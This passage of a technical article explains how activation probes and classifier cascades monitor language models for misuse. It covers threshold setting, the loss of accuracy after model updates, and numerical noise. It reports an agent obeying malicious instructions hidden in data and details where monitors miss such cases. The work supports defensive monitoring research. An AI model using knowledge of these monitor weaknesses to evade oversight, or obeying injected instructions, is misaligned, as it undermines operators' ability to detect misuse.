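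Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it raised training costs 22-fold. One layer's activations for a million tokens need about 16 gigabytes if each activation has 8,192 two-byte coordinates. For even a modest set of prompts of that length, one layer's activations don't fit in an accelerator's memory, and an all-layer probe would multiply the memory needed by the number of layers. Memory isn't a problem at run time, since the probe can process each activation as the model computes it and then discard it.

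Because the probes trained quickly, the researchers could try many designs. They trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Selecting the best seed lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average, while choosing a better pooling rule lowered it by up to 0.039. They also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best design reached a weighted error of 2.53%, about the same as the sliding-window probe.

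### Deferring the uncertain cases

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a prompted Gemini model, using two thresholds:

- at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes
- between the thresholds, the language model decides
- at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt without asking the language model

Deferring about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash also did better than Flash. But the confidence intervals overlap for most settings, and the researchers chose the best settings using the test data, so the size of the gain is uncertain. As in Anthropic's system, even occasional calls to a language model cost far more than the probe. At 8% deferral, the cascade is about 12 times cheaper than Flash, while the probe alone is more than 10,000 times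 cheaper.

The upper threshold saves little money, because confident detections are rare in real traffic. It also prevents the language model from checking harmless prompts that get a very high probe score. Anthropic's design sends every high-scoring exchange to the second classifier, which can overrule the probe. That seems the better choice where false alarms annoy many users. The upper threshold makes more sense if the language model tends to miss attacks that the probe detects with confidence.

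### Setting a threshold for rare events

Both systems depend on thresholds at which they refuse very few harmless messages, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that such a threshold exists. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored an AI agent based on Qwen2.5-7B for signs that it would obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it was reading. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. For the main monitors, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20% on the test data.

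The test was small and, by Gao's own criterion, had too few positive cases for a firm conclusion. Probes did better on two other tasks. A monitor that combined activations with information from the text caught 64% of high-stakes messages at the 5% threshold, with an AUROC of 0.957.

Repeated checks make false alarms more frequent. If a classifier checks an agent n times during a harmless task, with a false positive rate of p each time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

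1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, a task with ten checks has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance to 1% over twenty checks requires a false alarm rate of about 0.05% per check. Errors within one task are probably correlated, which lowers the chance of a false alarm per task, but an operator should still measure false alarms per task and not per check.

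Gao also gives the smallest number of independent harmless examples, m, from which one can set a threshold and be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is at most α:

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

These minimums apply when the threshold is set at the highest-scoring harmless example, and they don't show how many dangerous requests the classifier will then catch. The examples can come from ordinary traffic, but a few unlabelled dangerous messages can distort such a strict threshold. If one message in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 5,990 has about a 45% chance of containing at least one, and that message's score could set the threshold far too high. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring messages before setting the threshold. The same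 applies to fine-tuned classifiers.

### Probes after a model update

A probe's weights refer to directions in one model's activations, so updating that model can make the probe less accurate. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then retested them unchanged after twelve kinds of model update. The next table shows how often a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05 and how often it ended below 0.70. Quantization stores or computes a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, and QLoRA is LoRA training on a quantized model.

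| Update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

The frequency of large drops also depended on the concept. Across all updates, they occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes messages and 8% for probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. For high-stakes messages, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points. That recall figure is noisy because each test had at most about 150 negatives, but it suggests that an operator who checks only AUROC after an update could miss a large loss of recall.

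The updates mostly preserved the information. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, the new probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. An easier repair, which needs no labels, is to run the old and new models on the same texts and fit a matrix A that maps each new activation h′ to an approximation of the old one. The old probe then scores Ah′.

Suppose an update rotates the activations, so that a text's activation moves from (2, 0) to (1.2, 1.6). Its score on a probe with w = (1, 0) then falls from 2 to 1.2. The matrix A with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) turns the new activation h′ back into (2, 0). Since w·(Ah′) = (Aᵀw)·h′, the operator can replace w with Aᵀw = (0.6, 0.8) and apply it directly to the new activations. The repaired probe is still linear and takes no more compute to run.

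This repaired all 111 damaged probes on which Duan tried it. The criterion was lenient, as a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC. However, probes for personal information and harmful requests returned almost exactly to their original scores. The method requires the operator to keep the old model, or at least its activations on a set of texts.

Results from two small models can't establish how often probes fail on large ones, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) supports the general finding. On Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC after LoRA or QLoRA training on refusals. Probes that use each activation's similarity to the activations of fixed reference texts lost less than 5 points.

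Other studies found less damage. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred between base models (here, models not yet trained as assistants) and their finished versions with little loss when they read the tokens of the text itself, but transferred less well at the position where the model forms its answer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports successful transfer from base models to distilled successors. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, so reading earlier tokens might make a probe more durable. But in a small extra test, Duan found larger drops for probes on the model's responses, so the choice of token can't be the whole explanation.

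A separate fine-tuned classifier avoids this problem when it checks prompts, because its input is the same text whichever model answers. When it checks answers, updating the monitored model may change what that model writes, but the classifier's own weights and activations still match each other. A retrained last layer on the monitored model would need the same checks as a probe. If a developer replaces the model with one of a different width, the old w has the wrong number of entries and the developer must train a new probe. This takes little work if the labels concern only the text, because they remain valid.

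### Numerical noise

Activations can change slightly even when the model stays the same. A server processes requests in batches of varying size, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how it rounds them. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, varying the batch size and numerical precision. The probes classified film reviews and detected spam text messages.

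When the probes read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed between configurations, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. While the models were generating text, 2.8% of verdicts changed, mostly because rounding sometimes led the model to choose a different next token, after which the two runs continued with different text. In the 16-bit format most sensitive to rounding, changing the batch size made the two runs diverge by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12 to 0.15% where it had not.

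The same divergence would affect a fine-tuned classifier that reads the generated text, so it does not favor either method. Verdicts changed equally often in both directions, with little effect on AUROC, which suggests that the affected texts were close to the threshold. These changes matter to an operator mainly in audits, where rerunning a conversation may not reproduce the original alarm.

### Newer deployments and access to the model

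Anthropic has extended its use of probes from weapons to cyber misuse. Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks* reports that the company introduced cyber probes with Claude Opus 4.6 to flag potential misuse in real time. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the cyber chapter of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, states that Anthropic's monitoring of that model relies on probes for three categories of use.

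Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, acknowledges that the model's cyber classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. They cause fewer false alarms than Claude Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model is more capable at cyber tasks. The summary does not specify whether the classifiers are probes.

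Anthropic and Google run probes on models they own. A company that builds a product on another developer's closed model usually can't probe that model, so it needs a second model to classify any concept the developer doesn't monitor. With an open model, the company can add its own probe if its serving software exposes the activations without slowing the model down.
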